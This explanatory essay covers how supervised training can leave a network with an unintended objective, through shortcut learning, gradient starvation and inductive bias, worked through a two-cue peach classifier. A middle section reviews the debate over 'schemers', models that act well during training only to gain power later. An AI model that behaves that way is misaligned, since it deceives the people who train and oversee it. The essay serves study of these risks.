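# How supervised training can leave a model with an unintended objective

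## How a network is trained on labelled examples

Supervised learning builds software from examples instead of written instructions. People collect inputs, such as photographs, label each one with the answer they want, and run an algorithm that adjusts a neural network until its answers agree with theirs. Spam filters and medical image classifiers are trained this way, and chatbots are too, for part of their training. The people training a network can count how many of its answers are right, but they do not see what it bases them on. A network that correctly labels ten thousand photographs of cows may be responding to the animal, or to something else that appeared whenever a cow did. If a system acts on its answers, relying on the wrong distinction can lead it to competently pursue an objective that nobody chose.

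### Weights, labels and the perceptron rule

A neural network is a function that takes in a list of numbers and returns another list. For a photograph, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the output can be a single number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cow. The network computes its output through layers of simple units, each of which adds up the signals from the layer before and passes on a result. Each connection multiplies its signal by a number called a *weight*, and each unit after the input layer adds a constant called a *bias*. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) describes a tiny network with 42 weights and 10 biases; large language models have billions. Weights and biases together determine which function the network computes, and because training adjusts both in the same way, "the weights" usually refers to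 both.

A *label* is the answer a person supplied for an input, such as 1 for "cow" and 0 for "no cow". The person may have recognised the cow by its horns, udder or outline, but the training algorithm receives only the 1.

The perceptron, a classifier that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s, uses the oldest rule for learning from labels. *Efficiency versus Convergence of Boolean Kernels for On-Line Learning Algorithms* (2011) describes a two-class version in which all weights start at zero. The perceptron multiplies each input number by its weight, adds up the products, and outputs yes if the sum is zero or more, and no otherwise. If the output is no but the label is yes, the rule adds the input numbers to the weights, and in the opposite case it subtracts them. The weights stay the same after a correct output.

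Suppose the input is (1, 2) and the current weights are (0.5, −1). The sum is 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1.5, so the perceptron outputs no. If the label is yes, the weights become (1.5, 1), and the sum for the same input rises to 3.5. The next time this example appears, the perceptron classifies it correctly and the weights don't change.

Rosenblatt's laboratory built the rule into a machine, the Mark I, which sensed patterns through a grid of 400 photoresistors. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes its memory as the positions of 512 potentiometers (adjustable resistors), each turned by a small electric motor. The operator presented a pattern, compared the machine's responses with the required ones, and threw a switch for each wrong response. Only those switches passed a corrective voltage to the motors, which at full voltage turned the shafts about a sixteenth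 of a revolution per minute.

A theorem from the same period guarantees that the rule works whenever a perceptron can do the task. If no input vector is longer than R, and some set of weights u puts every example on the correct side with a margin of at least ξ, the perceptron makes at most R²‖u‖²/ξ² mistakes, however long the sequence of examples. The bound does not determine which weights the perceptron ends up with when several sets would fit the examples.

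### Moving every weight against the gradient

The perceptron rule makes no difference between an answer that is barely right and one that is right by a wide margin. Modern training replaces the verdict of right or wrong with a *loss*, a number for how far the network's answers are from the labels. For a yes-or-no question the usual choice is the cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. A network that gives a photograph of a cow a probability of 0.6 incurs a loss of 0.51. At 0.99 the loss is 0.01. Training then lowers the loss in many small steps, each of which has the form

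w ← w − η × gradient

Here w stands for the weights, and the arrow means "replace the old value with". The *gradient* contains one number for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. The minus sign makes each weight move in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights with the most influence on the loss move furthest. The Greek letter η (eta) is the learning rate, a small positive number that people choose to set the length of the step. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that training is slow if η is too small, and that if η is too large, the steps can overshoot the best weights or even carry the network further and further away from them.

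For a network with a single layer of weights, *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the gradient of the cross-entropy as the error (the output minus the label) times the input. The cow photograph from earlier has an output of 0.6 and a label of 1. For a connection whose input is 2, the gradient entry is (0.6 − 1) × 2 = −0.8, so with η = 0.1 the weight rises by 0.08. If the output had been 0.99, the weight would have risen by only 0.002, so answers that are nearly right barely change the weights. The error depends only on the output and the label, not on how the network arrived at the output.

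The two rules are more similar than they look. *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* (Rachkovskij, Osipov and colleagues, 2026) defines a loss that is zero when the correct class has the highest score and otherwise equals the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct class's score. With that loss and η = 1, a step against the gradient is exactly Rosenblatt's correction. Cross-entropy, by contrast, never quite reaches zero, so every example continues to affect the weights a little. In practice, as *Machine Learning* (2025) describes, the algorithm takes a small batch of examples, averages their gradients, updates the weights and moves on to the next batch, rather than going through the whole data set before each step.

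Training a network with several layers requires a way to compute the gradient for weights far from the output. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) gave the procedure that made such training practical. A forward pass computes the output, then a backward pass carries the error layer by layer towards the input and finds how much each weight contributed to it. The labels specify the desired output, while the procedure determines the states of the units in the middle, which the paper calls hidden and describes as "not specified by the task".

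Rumelhart and his co-authors demonstrated this freedom with two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, which together held 24 people and 104 facts of the form "Christopher's wife is Penelope". The input had a separate unit for each person, so nothing in it marked anyone's age or nationality. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the facts, one hidden unit separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another the branch of the family. The network also completed the four facts left out of training. No label specified a person's generation or branch; the network learned these features because they helped to lower the error. A person might have picked the same features, but the task was so tidy that there was not much else to find.

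### Training data, held-out data and deployment

The four facts that the network never trained on are a small set of *held-out data*. Developers usually divide their labelled examples at random. They adjust the network's weights using only the larger part, the *training data*, and use the rest to measure how well the network does on new examples. The network is then deployed, meaning that it receives inputs from actual use, mostly without labels.

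Textbooks say that the training and held-out examples are "drawn from the same distribution". The distribution is the process that produces the examples, together with how often it produces each kind. For the cow photographs, it includes the photographers, the farms they visited, the season, and how somebody chose pictures for the collection. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain that the mechanism that generates the data and the mechanism that samples from it must both be the same for the two sets. Splitting a single collection at random meets this condition. A network that has only memorised its training pictures will do badly on the held-out ones, but a good score is evidence only about how the network handles pictures from the same source.

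After deployment, a network may meet situations that differ from those in training. This difference is called a *distribution shift*. *Machine Learning Q and AI*, a textbook by Sebastian Raschka, gives the example of a spam filter whose users receive much longer messages than those in the training data, from senders in another time zone. The messages have changed but the definition of spam has not, which makes this a *covariate shift*. The chapter "Environment and Distribution Shift" in *Dive into Deep Learning* distinguishes it from *label shift*, in which the proportions of the labels change (more patients have the disease, with the same symptoms as before), and from *concept shift*, in which people change what the labels mean. Covariate shift is the most relevant to what a network has learned, because if the network starts to get cows wrong while the definition of a cow stays the same,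 the fault lies in what it was using to recognise them.

A system's own decisions can also cause the shift. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender who notices that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default, so the lender starts approving loans based on footwear. Soon all applicants wear Oxfords, without having become more creditworthy.

### The same pattern in language models

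A language model is a network that takes in a text and returns a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. In its first and longest stage of training, pre-training, the label is the word that came next in some existing text. *Fine-tuning* is further training of this model on a smaller set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a collection of radiological images as one example of such a set. For a chatbot, the set is typically a few thousand questions or more, each with a sample answer. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each word of the sample answer, and the weights move against the gradient as before. Someone who writes a careful answer to a medical question may want the model to learn honesty about uncertainty, caution, or a polite tone, but the loss measures only how probable the model made the words of that answer.

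In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own output instead of being given a sample answer, and a person or a program assigns that output a reward, a number that is high for desirable outputs and low for undesirable ones. In the simplest methods, the update makes each output more probable in proportion to its reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes training on human preferences from training on verifiable rewards, which suits mathematics and code because a program can check the result. Unlike in supervised training, the model's own behaviour generates the data, so the training distribution changes as the model does. The question of what the model learned has the same structure in both, though. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) puts them in a single framework, in which training selects a function by how it scores on the training data.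 The function maps images to labels in a classifier, and observations to actions in reinforcement learning. The reward for a correct sum is the same however the model calculated it.

### Intended concept, learned rule and proxy

Most photographs of cows show them standing on grass. Suppose people label a large collection of pictures as "cow" or "no cow" and train a network on them. The *intended concept* is the distinction the labellers had in mind: whether there is a cow in the picture. The *learned rule* is the function from pictures to answers that the trained network actually computes. It covers every possible picture, including kinds that nobody has tried. Grass is a *proxy*, a feature that accompanies the intended one in training but may not do so later. The labels are all correct, and grass appears with cows in the pictures because farmers usually keep cows on it.

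Networks do pick up this proxy. Geirhos and colleagues report that classifiers with good scores failed on cows in unusual places, such as a beach, and that one system described green hills with no animals as a "herd of grazing sheep". Such a network may still use features of the cow itself. A learned rule can combine the animal's outline, the texture of its coat and the colour of the ground, so the beach failure shows only that the ground influenced the result more than the labellers would have wanted. Nothing in the network marks which features were intended, and Geirhos and colleagues write that which solution counts as the intended one lies in the eye of the beholder.

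The builders of the Mark I knew that one set of patterns can be classified in several ways. Hay and colleagues listed position in the field of view, geometric form, frequency of occurrence and size among the properties the machine might use, and wrote that an operator could "generally" train it to use the one they wanted. Sixty years later, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network sorted the pictures by position rather than by shape, as people do, and it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other corners.

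## Why the error signal cannot separate two rules that give the same answers

The network that sorted stars from moons by position gave the right answers on its training pictures, so hardly any error was left to push it towards using shape. The same thing can happen in a model with only two weights, which is small enough to work through by hand.

### Two models with the same loss and the same gradient

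Suppose a packing plant wants a camera to tell ripe peaches from unripe ones. Software reduces each photograph to two numbers. The skin cue is +1 if the skin has the colour of ripe fruit and −1 if it does not. The cloth cue is +3 if the peach lies on dark cloth and −3 if it lies on light cloth. Nobody at the plant cares about the cloth, but by accident the photographer laid every ripe peach on dark cloth and every unripe one on light cloth. The labels are all correct, with 1 for ripe and 0 for unripe. The model's probability that a peach is ripe is

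p = σ(w₁ × skin + w₂ × cloth)

The function σ turns the score in the brackets, which can be any number, into a probability. Its formula is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so a score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 4 becomes 0.98, and −4 becomes 0.02.

With the weights (4, 0), the model uses only the skin; call it the skin model. With the weights (0.4, 1.2) it relies mostly on the background, so call that one the cloth model. A ripe training peach has the cues (1, 3). The skin model's score for it is 4 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 4. The cloth model's score is 0.4 × 1 + 1.2 × 3, which is also 4, and the cloth supplies 3.6 of it. The gradient is again the error (p minus the label) times the inputs, so it comes out the same as well. The models differ only on a peach that the photographer never took, a ripe one on light cloth:

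| | Skin model (4, 0) | Cloth model (0.4, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ripe peach on dark cloth (in training)** | | |
| Score | 4 | 4 |
| Probability of "ripe" | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Loss | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Gradient | (−0.018, −0.054) | (−0.018, −0.054) |
| **Ripe peach on light cloth (not in training)** | | |
| Score | 4 | −3.2 |
| Probability of "ripe" | 0.98 | 0.04 |

Unripe training peaches do not separate the models either. Both models give them a score of −4, and because the error and both cues change sign together, the gradient is the same as for a ripe peach. More photographs taken in the same way would only repeat these two cases. Any weights for which w₁ + 3w₂ = 4 fit the photographs equally well, including (−2, 2), under which ripe-looking skin counts as evidence that the peach is unripe.

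According to Shah and colleagues, a model can go wrong in new situations whenever two settings of its weights both do well on the training data but behave differently on other data. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, use the term "underspecification gap" for the difference between the information in a data set and the information needed to perform as desired. In the peach example, the missing information is that the cloth doesn't matter. The photographer could have said so, but neither the photographs nor the labels contain that fact.

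### Training from zero

Because the gradients are equal, training does not move the model from one of these solutions to the other. Which one it reaches depends on its starting weights and how training updates them. If both weights start at zero, the model gives every peach a probability of 0.5. The gradient is then (−0.5, −1.5), and with a learning rate of 0.1 the weights become (0.05, 0.15). At the next step this probability is 0.62, the error is smaller, and the weights become (0.088, 0.263). Every gradient on these photographs is a multiple of (1, 3), so w₂ stays at three times w₁. After 50 to 60 steps the weights reach (0.4, 1.2), which is the cloth model.

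The cloth cue supplies nine tenths of the score because its input is three times as large as the other cue's, a size nobody chose for its relevance to peaches. The larger input makes the cloth weight grow three times as fast, and the model then multiplies that weight by the same larger input.

Even a model that starts with the intended rule does not keep it exactly. If training continues from the skin model, the small remaining errors move the weights in the ratio of one to three. After about 350 steps, the weights are (4.2, 0.6). The model is more confident about the training peaches, but its probability for a ripe peach on light cloth has fallen from 0.98 to 0.92.

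The fixed ratio is specific to plain gradient descent. Adam, a popular variant, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. With Adam, both weights would grow at the same pace, to about (1, 1), but a ripe peach on light cloth would still get a probability of only 0.12. The choice of algorithm can matter more in larger networks. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports an experiment on artificial data with a simple spurious pattern and a more complex real one. A three-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the small-batch method from the previous section, relied heavily on the simple pattern, while the same network trained with Adam made more use of the real one.

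### What one contrary photograph does

Now the photographer adds a ripe peach on light cloth, with the label 1. The skin model gives it 0.98, so its loss is 0.018 and its weights barely move. The cloth model gives it 0.04, so its loss is 3.24. Its gradient is (−0.96, 2.88), so a training step raises the skin weight and lowers the cloth weight. One step changes the weights from (0.4, 1.2) to (0.50, 0.91). After four steps on this photograph alone, they are (0.73, 0.21) and the model's answer is "ripe".

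Something similar happens in networks that learn from images. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits tinted so that colour usually matches the label. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) tracked how much individual units relied on colour in a network trained on this dataset with a high learning rate. That reliance grew until a large gradient update "reset" it. The paper tentatively attributes such updates to digits in the unexpected colour that the network had misclassified.

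However, a contrary photograph is seldom the only one used in training. If it is one of a thousand, the other 999 still have an error of 0.018 each under the cloth model, which adds up to about 18, against 0.96 for the contrary one. The cloth weight therefore keeps rising at first, and starts to fall only when the total error on the ordinary photographs drops below the error on the contrary one. The two-weight model does eventually come to rely on the skin, because only the skin fits all thousand photographs, but this takes a great many steps.

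A cue's size can matter even when the cues don't match perfectly, but in a model this simple it matters more when they do. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built data sets from two noisy cues that sometimes disagreed, and made one cue larger. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs as the peach model does, stayed close to the best possible use of the two cues. Models with a single hidden layer of nonlinear units relied too much on the larger cue, and if it was large enough, they relied on it more than on a smaller cue that predicted the label better.

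Real photographs also contain thousands of other numbers, so a network can keep using the cloth and memorise the contrary photograph from some chance detail, such as a scratch on that peach. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed this in a linear model with 300 inputs. One input matched the label every time. Another was ten times as large and matched it in 90% of cases, and the remaining 298 were random noise. The model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, including the hundred or so in which the large input was wrong. On new examples in which that input was wrong, the model was right only about 30% of the time. It had fitted the contrary training examples through their noise, and after 50,000 passes through the data it still had not switched to the input that was always right.

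Gradient descent on separable data approaches the solution that uses the smallest weights to get every example right by a fixed margin. A cue with large values needs only a small weight, and with enough noise inputs, memorising a few exceptions also takes only small weights. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) concludes from a review of related work that success in training, learning the signal and fitting noise "need not advance together". The number of contrary examples a training set needs therefore depends on how easily the network can memorise them.

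### Gradient starvation

Memorising can leave a useful cue unused, and so can a shrinking error. Suppose a model has learned to use the cloth alone, and its score for a ripe training peach has reached 4. The skin is as informative as it was at the start, but the error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018. The skin weight now grows at about a twenty-eighth of its original speed, and its growth slows further as the model becomes more confident.

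Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They analysed a simplified network in which every example of a class has one feature, a tenth of the examples also have a second, and neither feature occurs outside the class. By the time the network is 99.99% confident about examples with only the common feature, it gives an example with only the rare one at most a 72% probability of belonging to the class.

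In another experiment, researchers brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a set of photographs. A standard network trained on some of the altered photographs classified all of them correctly, including those held out from training. It classified only 43.2% of the original test photographs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Whiskers and ears were as visible in the altered photographs as before, but the network had already reduced its error by using brightness.

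Two years later, Pezeshki and colleagues gave the fullest early treatment in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), which included an exact definition of the term. In the peach example, the cloth starves the skin if strengthening the cloth cue lowers the trained network's response to the skin. They proved that this happens with the cross-entropy loss when two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled. In one demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two groups of points on a plane. At first it needed both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, switching to Adam, and adding several standard techniques against overfitting all failed to bring the curve back.

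The Colored MNIST experiment in "Gradient Starvation" is weaker evidence for starvation than another of the paper's larger experiments, though the two are often cited together. A network with ordinary training scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on a test that reversed the link between colour and label. The task deliberately mislabels a quarter of the digits, so shape could predict at most 75% of the labels, while colour predicted 80% to 90%. Using colour was therefore the better way to lower the training loss, and gradient starvation is not needed to explain the result.

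In the experiment with celebrity photographs, the network had to tell blond hair from dark, which it could have done from the hair alone. Only 1,387 of the 162,000 training photographs showed blond men. The network reached 94.6% accuracy overall but only 40.4% on blond men, its worst group. More than a thousand photographs of blond men were not enough to make it rely on hair alone, though the experiment cannot separate the effects of gradient starvation and memorisation.

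Gradient starvation can also be useful. If the cue that a network learns first is still reliable after deployment, the lack of remaining error protects the network from fitting accidental details. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why neural networks generalise well. They illustrate the harmful case with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that has learned to follow the arrows makes no mistakes on the book, so it has no error left from which to learn chess. Learning the arrows is harmful only because it stops the network from learning anything else from the games, which contain the information it would need to learn chess.

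The 2020 proof applies to linearised networks, which are so wide that their individual weights hardly change during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a similar result for an ordinary two-layer network on one task. The correct label depends on whether two inputs have different signs, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input is a shortcut that agrees with the label in most examples. Early in training, the network's responses to the shortcut and to the real pattern both grow, but the response to the shortcut has a large head start. Once the shortcut gives confident right answers on most examples, the network's response to the real pattern grows exponentially more slowly.

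If examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label are rare enough, the network ends up almost always wrong on them and almost always right on the rest. This happens even with about as many training examples as the network would need to learn the real pattern if there were no shortcut. For a larger, fixed share of contrary examples, LaBonte and Muthukumar give simulations and an idealised calculation, but not a full proof. In the simulations, some units learned the real pattern later in training, while others kept the shortcut.

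A related effect appears when training has several stages. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and then let them choose between objects. An agent trained first on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start. The first agent already went towards red things, which earned it most of the reward in the second stage. Brown and Young link the pattern to gradient starvation and to networks' tendency to become harder to change as training goes on. Their experiments do not separate the two explanations, and they trained each agent only once.

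### Whether access to the weights solves the problem

Some people who are optimistic about controlling AI object that this account treats a network as a black box. Developers can read and change every weight, and the gradient contains an entry for each one. They argue that training therefore changes the mechanism that produces the answers, which gives developers much more control over what a network learns than a teacher has over what a pupil learns when the teacher sees only exam results.

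The gradient is used to adjust the weights inside the network. Its entry for each weight is the product of two factors: how the loss changes with the output, and how the output changes with that weight. Only the first factor involves the label, and for a given label it depends only on the output. In the peach model, the second factor is just the input, so the skin model and the cloth model get identical gradients. In a network with more layers, the second factor also depends on the other weights, so two networks that give the same answers will usually get different gradients.

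The difference need not favour the intended rule, though. Suppose each cue passes through two weights in a row, so that the score is a₁ × b₁ × skin + a₂ × b₂ × cloth. One network has a₁ = b₁ = 2 and zeros on the cloth path, and another has a₂ = b₂ = 1.155 and zeros on the skin path. Both give a ripe training peach a score of 4. In the network that uses skin, every gradient entry on the cloth path is zero, because each weight's entry is multiplied by the other weight on its path, which is zero. Training therefore strengthens only the skin path in that network and, for the same reason, only the cloth path in the other. The gradients differ between the networks, but in each they reinforce the cue it already uses. A developer with full access to the weights could replace one network with the other, but would first have to know which cue each network used and that skin was the intended one.

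Developers can also add a term to the loss that depends directly on the weights. The most common one, *weight decay*, penalises the sum of their squares. This sum is 16 for the skin model and 1.6 for the cloth model, so weight decay favours the cloth model. Pezeshki and colleagues propose penalising large scores instead, which raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of celebrity photographs to 83%. Those photographs included contrary examples, but the peach data has none. Both peach models give scores of 4 and −4, so this penalty is the same for both.

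Weight decay favours the cloth because the software recorded it with larger numbers than the skin. If the software had recorded the cloth as +⅓ and −⅓ instead of +3 and −3, the smallest weights that give a training peach a score of 4 would be 3.6 for the skin and 1.2 for the cloth. The skin would then supply nine tenths of the score, and a ripe peach on light cloth would get a probability of 0.96. The photographs, the labels and what the people at the plant wanted would be the same.

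## What decides which of the fitting rules is learned

In the peach example, the data alone did not determine which rule the model learned. Researchers use the term *inductive bias* for whatever makes a learner settle on one rule rather than another when both fit the data. A learner needs some inductive bias, because without it the learner would have no basis for an answer about anything it had not already seen.

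### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose the software at the packing plant reduces each photograph to three yes-or-no cues: whether the skin has the colour of ripe fruit, whether the cloth is dark, and whether the peach still has a leaf. It can then distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of photograph. Each way of sorting these eight kinds into "ripe" and "unripe" is a possible concept. There are 2^8 = 256 such concepts, including "ripe skin", "ripe skin or a leaf, but not both", and many with no short description.

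Now someone labels four of the eight kinds. Each label rules out half of the remaining concepts, so their number falls from 256 to 128, then 64, 32 and 16. The last 16 give the same answers for the labelled kinds and cover every possible combination of answers for the other four. For any unlabelled kind, eight of them answer "ripe" and eight answer "unripe". Three more labels still don't determine the answer for the last kind, because the two remaining concepts give different answers for it.

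The number of possible concepts grows quickly with the size of the input. In *Magical Categories*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, considers black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. Each concept sorts all of these images into two groups, which makes 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. A learner with no inductive bias would need a label for every possible image to find the right concept. Yudkowsky concludes that supervised learning is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias". He was arguing against a proposal to teach machines what happiness is by showing them happy faces. He points out that an image contains no extra bit marking it as a positive example, so it is positive only relative to the concept somebody has in mind.

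The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point in the 1950s with an invented colour word. An object is *grue* if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both the prediction that emeralds first examined after the date will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. Grue seems contrived because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman answered that which concept counts as simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define green.

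The no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s, show that if every possible concept counts equally, all learning algorithms have the same average accuracy on inputs outside the training set. With the 16 remaining peach concepts, any guess about an unlabelled kind is right for eight of them and wrong for the other eight. An algorithm can beat chance only if some concepts are more common in the world than others and its bias favours the common ones.

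Training doesn't pick a concept at random, although the counts above treat it as if it did. The weights that fit the original two-cue photographs form the line w₁ + 3w₂ = 4. On one side of the point (2, ⅔), the model classifies a ripe peach on light cloth as ripe, and on the other side as unripe. Both halves of the line are infinitely long, so counting solutions favours neither, yet training from zero weights ends at the cloth model every time.

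### The dispute over counting arguments

Several arguments in AI safety about the goals of future systems depend on counting. One, set out in Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023), concerns *schemers*, models that behave well during training only in order to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that does well without scheming has to value gold coins, something that almost always accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value nearly anything, because it would collect the coins just to get through training. Schemers therefore have more possible goals, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

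Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts its last step, which holds only if training is about equally likely to select each model. He notes that people build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still have eaten at a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Even if schemers' goals outnumbered the others by 2^100 to one (a ratio Carlsmith made up), a process that halves the possibilities at each step would need only 100 extra steps to cancel that out. He relies instead on a "hazy" version, which he admits is informal: many goals would lead to scheming, nobody has a strong account of why training would avoid it, and so the possibility deserves substantial weight.

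Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions. They point out that the same reasoning would prove that networks cannot learn to add. Numbers with up to four digits form 100 million ordered pairs, with 19,999 possible sums. If a network is trained on 992 of these addition problems, 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions fit the training data. The share of these functions that gets even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Yet networks trained this way do generalise to problems outside the training set.

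Networks can also learn functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks classified nearly all their training examples correctly but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% and ended at weights quite close to those of the bad networks. Belrose and Pope conclude that gradient descent's choice among the functions that fit is far from random, and they put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

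In the Alignment Forum discussion of the essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that this example counts functions when it should count programs. Suppose a learner can either draw a straight line through some points or memorise the points one by one. Only one function is the line, while endless functions match the memorised points and differ elsewhere. But there are also endless programs that draw the line, since code that has no effect can be added to the shortest one. Another commenter pictured a network as a one-megabyte file, or eight million bits. If a table of memorised answers fills half the file, the other four million bits can hold anything, which gives 2^4,000,000 versions of the table. By the same count, a rule that fits into a kilobyte has 2^7,992,000 versions. Counting programs thus leads to the correct prediction that networks generalise. Whether such counts carry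 over to neural networks was disputed, and Hubinger granted that his assumptions might be wrong.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) applies an old geometry puzzle to this debate to show why the choice of what to count matters. An equilateral triangle is drawn with its corners on a circle, and then a random chord, a straight line between two points of the circle, is added. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is one third if its end points are picked at random, one half if it is drawn at a right angle to a radius through a random point on that radius, and one quarter if its midpoint is picked at random inside the circle. The question has no single answer until the method of choosing the chord is specified. In the comments, the post's author adds a case from biology. Of all the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only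 a vanishing share would produce legs, yet evolution has produced legs easily. The author still accepts a count as weak evidence when people know little about the selection process.

Belrose and Pope's addition example refutes any argument that treats all fitting functions as equally likely, but it has less bearing on the choice between two rules that both generalise to new examples. The cloth model has not overfitted, because it correctly classifies every further photograph that the same photographer takes in the same way. A bias towards rules that generalise in this sense does not favour a rule based on the skin over one based on the cloth.

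Belrose and Pope also argue that networks must be strongly biased towards generalising "the way humans want", because they would otherwise have no economic value. A commenter instead attributed part of the success of finished products to corrections by developers. When a network generalises badly, its developers guess what was missing from the data, collect more and train again, which only works for failures that somebody notices.

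The comparison with addition fails in another way for schemers. A memorised table fails on the first new sum, but a later comment on the essay points out that a capable schemer would give the right answers throughout training, whatever its goal. The lack of overfitting in ordinary networks is therefore not direct evidence against scheming, though the comment assumes a model that can already plan such a deception.

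The part of the counting argument that still holds is arithmetic: many rules fit the same correct labels. Claiming that training will probably produce a bad rule, or a good one, requires evidence about training.

### What pulls training towards one rule

Researchers most often discuss a bias towards simplicity. The post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) offers an intuitive reason for it. A simple goal fixes fewer of a network's weights and leaves the rest free. In a space with three weights, fixing one leaves a surface of solutions, while fixing two leaves only a line. A search through the space is more likely to run into the surface. The post does not test this idea but proposes experiments, such as retraining many slightly altered copies of a network and measuring how widely the solutions spread.

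*Singular learning theory*, a mathematical theory that Sumio Watanabe developed, makes this intuition more precise. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply it to AI alignment. The theory describes Bayesian inference, an idealised form of learning that gives every setting of the weights a probability according to how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. Each solution, together with the settings close to it, has a penalty of roughly

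n × L + λ × log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average loss, and λ (lambda) measures its complexity. If the weights can change a good deal without raising the loss, λ is low. The solution with the lowest penalty is the most probable.

Suppose a complex solution has an average loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a λ 10 higher. With 1,000 examples, the better fit lowers the complex solution's penalty by 10, while the extra complexity raises it by 69, so the simple solution is far more probable despite its higher loss. The complex solution becomes more probable at about 9,100 examples. If both fit equally well, however, only their complexity matters, and more examples of the same kind strengthen the preference for the simple solution instead of correcting it.

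Gradient descent follows a single path through the weights instead of comparing all settings, so it can end up at weights that are improbable under the theory. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that the theory has been a useful guide in experiments with real networks. They also cite evidence that small language models first learn which words tend to follow each other, then longer sequences, and only later structures such as nested brackets. Gradient starvation can keep a later, more complex rule from developing at all.

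More training can change which rule a network learns, though. Carlsmith mentions cases in which a network first fits its training data perfectly but does badly on new examples, then improves on the new examples as training continues. Both solutions fit the training data, and he suggests that the extra training gives the inductive bias time to take effect.

Simplicity in this sense depends on the network, just as the simplicity of "green" depends on a language. The skin and cloth rules each need one weight, but the cloth rule was easier to learn because the numbers for the cloth were larger. Researchers call a cue that strongly influences learning *salient*. The network's architecture, meaning how its units connect, also affects which cues are salient. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, passes the same small filters over every part of a picture. It can recognise a shape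 wherever it appears, but needs extra machinery to register the shape's position. Position would therefore have been harder for such a network to use in telling stars from moons than it was for the plain three-layer network.

Training usually starts from small random weights, so chance also affects which rule is learned. If the peach model starts at (2, 0) instead of zero, it ends at (2.2, 0.6), and the probability it assigns to "ripe" for a ripe peach on light cloth is 0.60 instead of 0.04. With starting weights drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about 4% of training runs produce a model that gets this peach right. If the starting weights are a tenth as large, almost none do. In this model, the size of the cues influences the result much more than the random starting weights do.

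After pre-training, a model starts fine-tuning with features it has already learned instead of from a random state. The model at (2, 0) behaves as if earlier training had already taught it to look at skin. A language model starts with many more features. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite research that found patterns of activity inside such models corresponding to individual people, emotions and programming concepts. Fine-tuning can then lower the loss by making the model rely more on a feature it already has, which takes a smaller change than building a new one. This helps only if the most readily available feature is the intended one.

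### Preferences of agents in a maze

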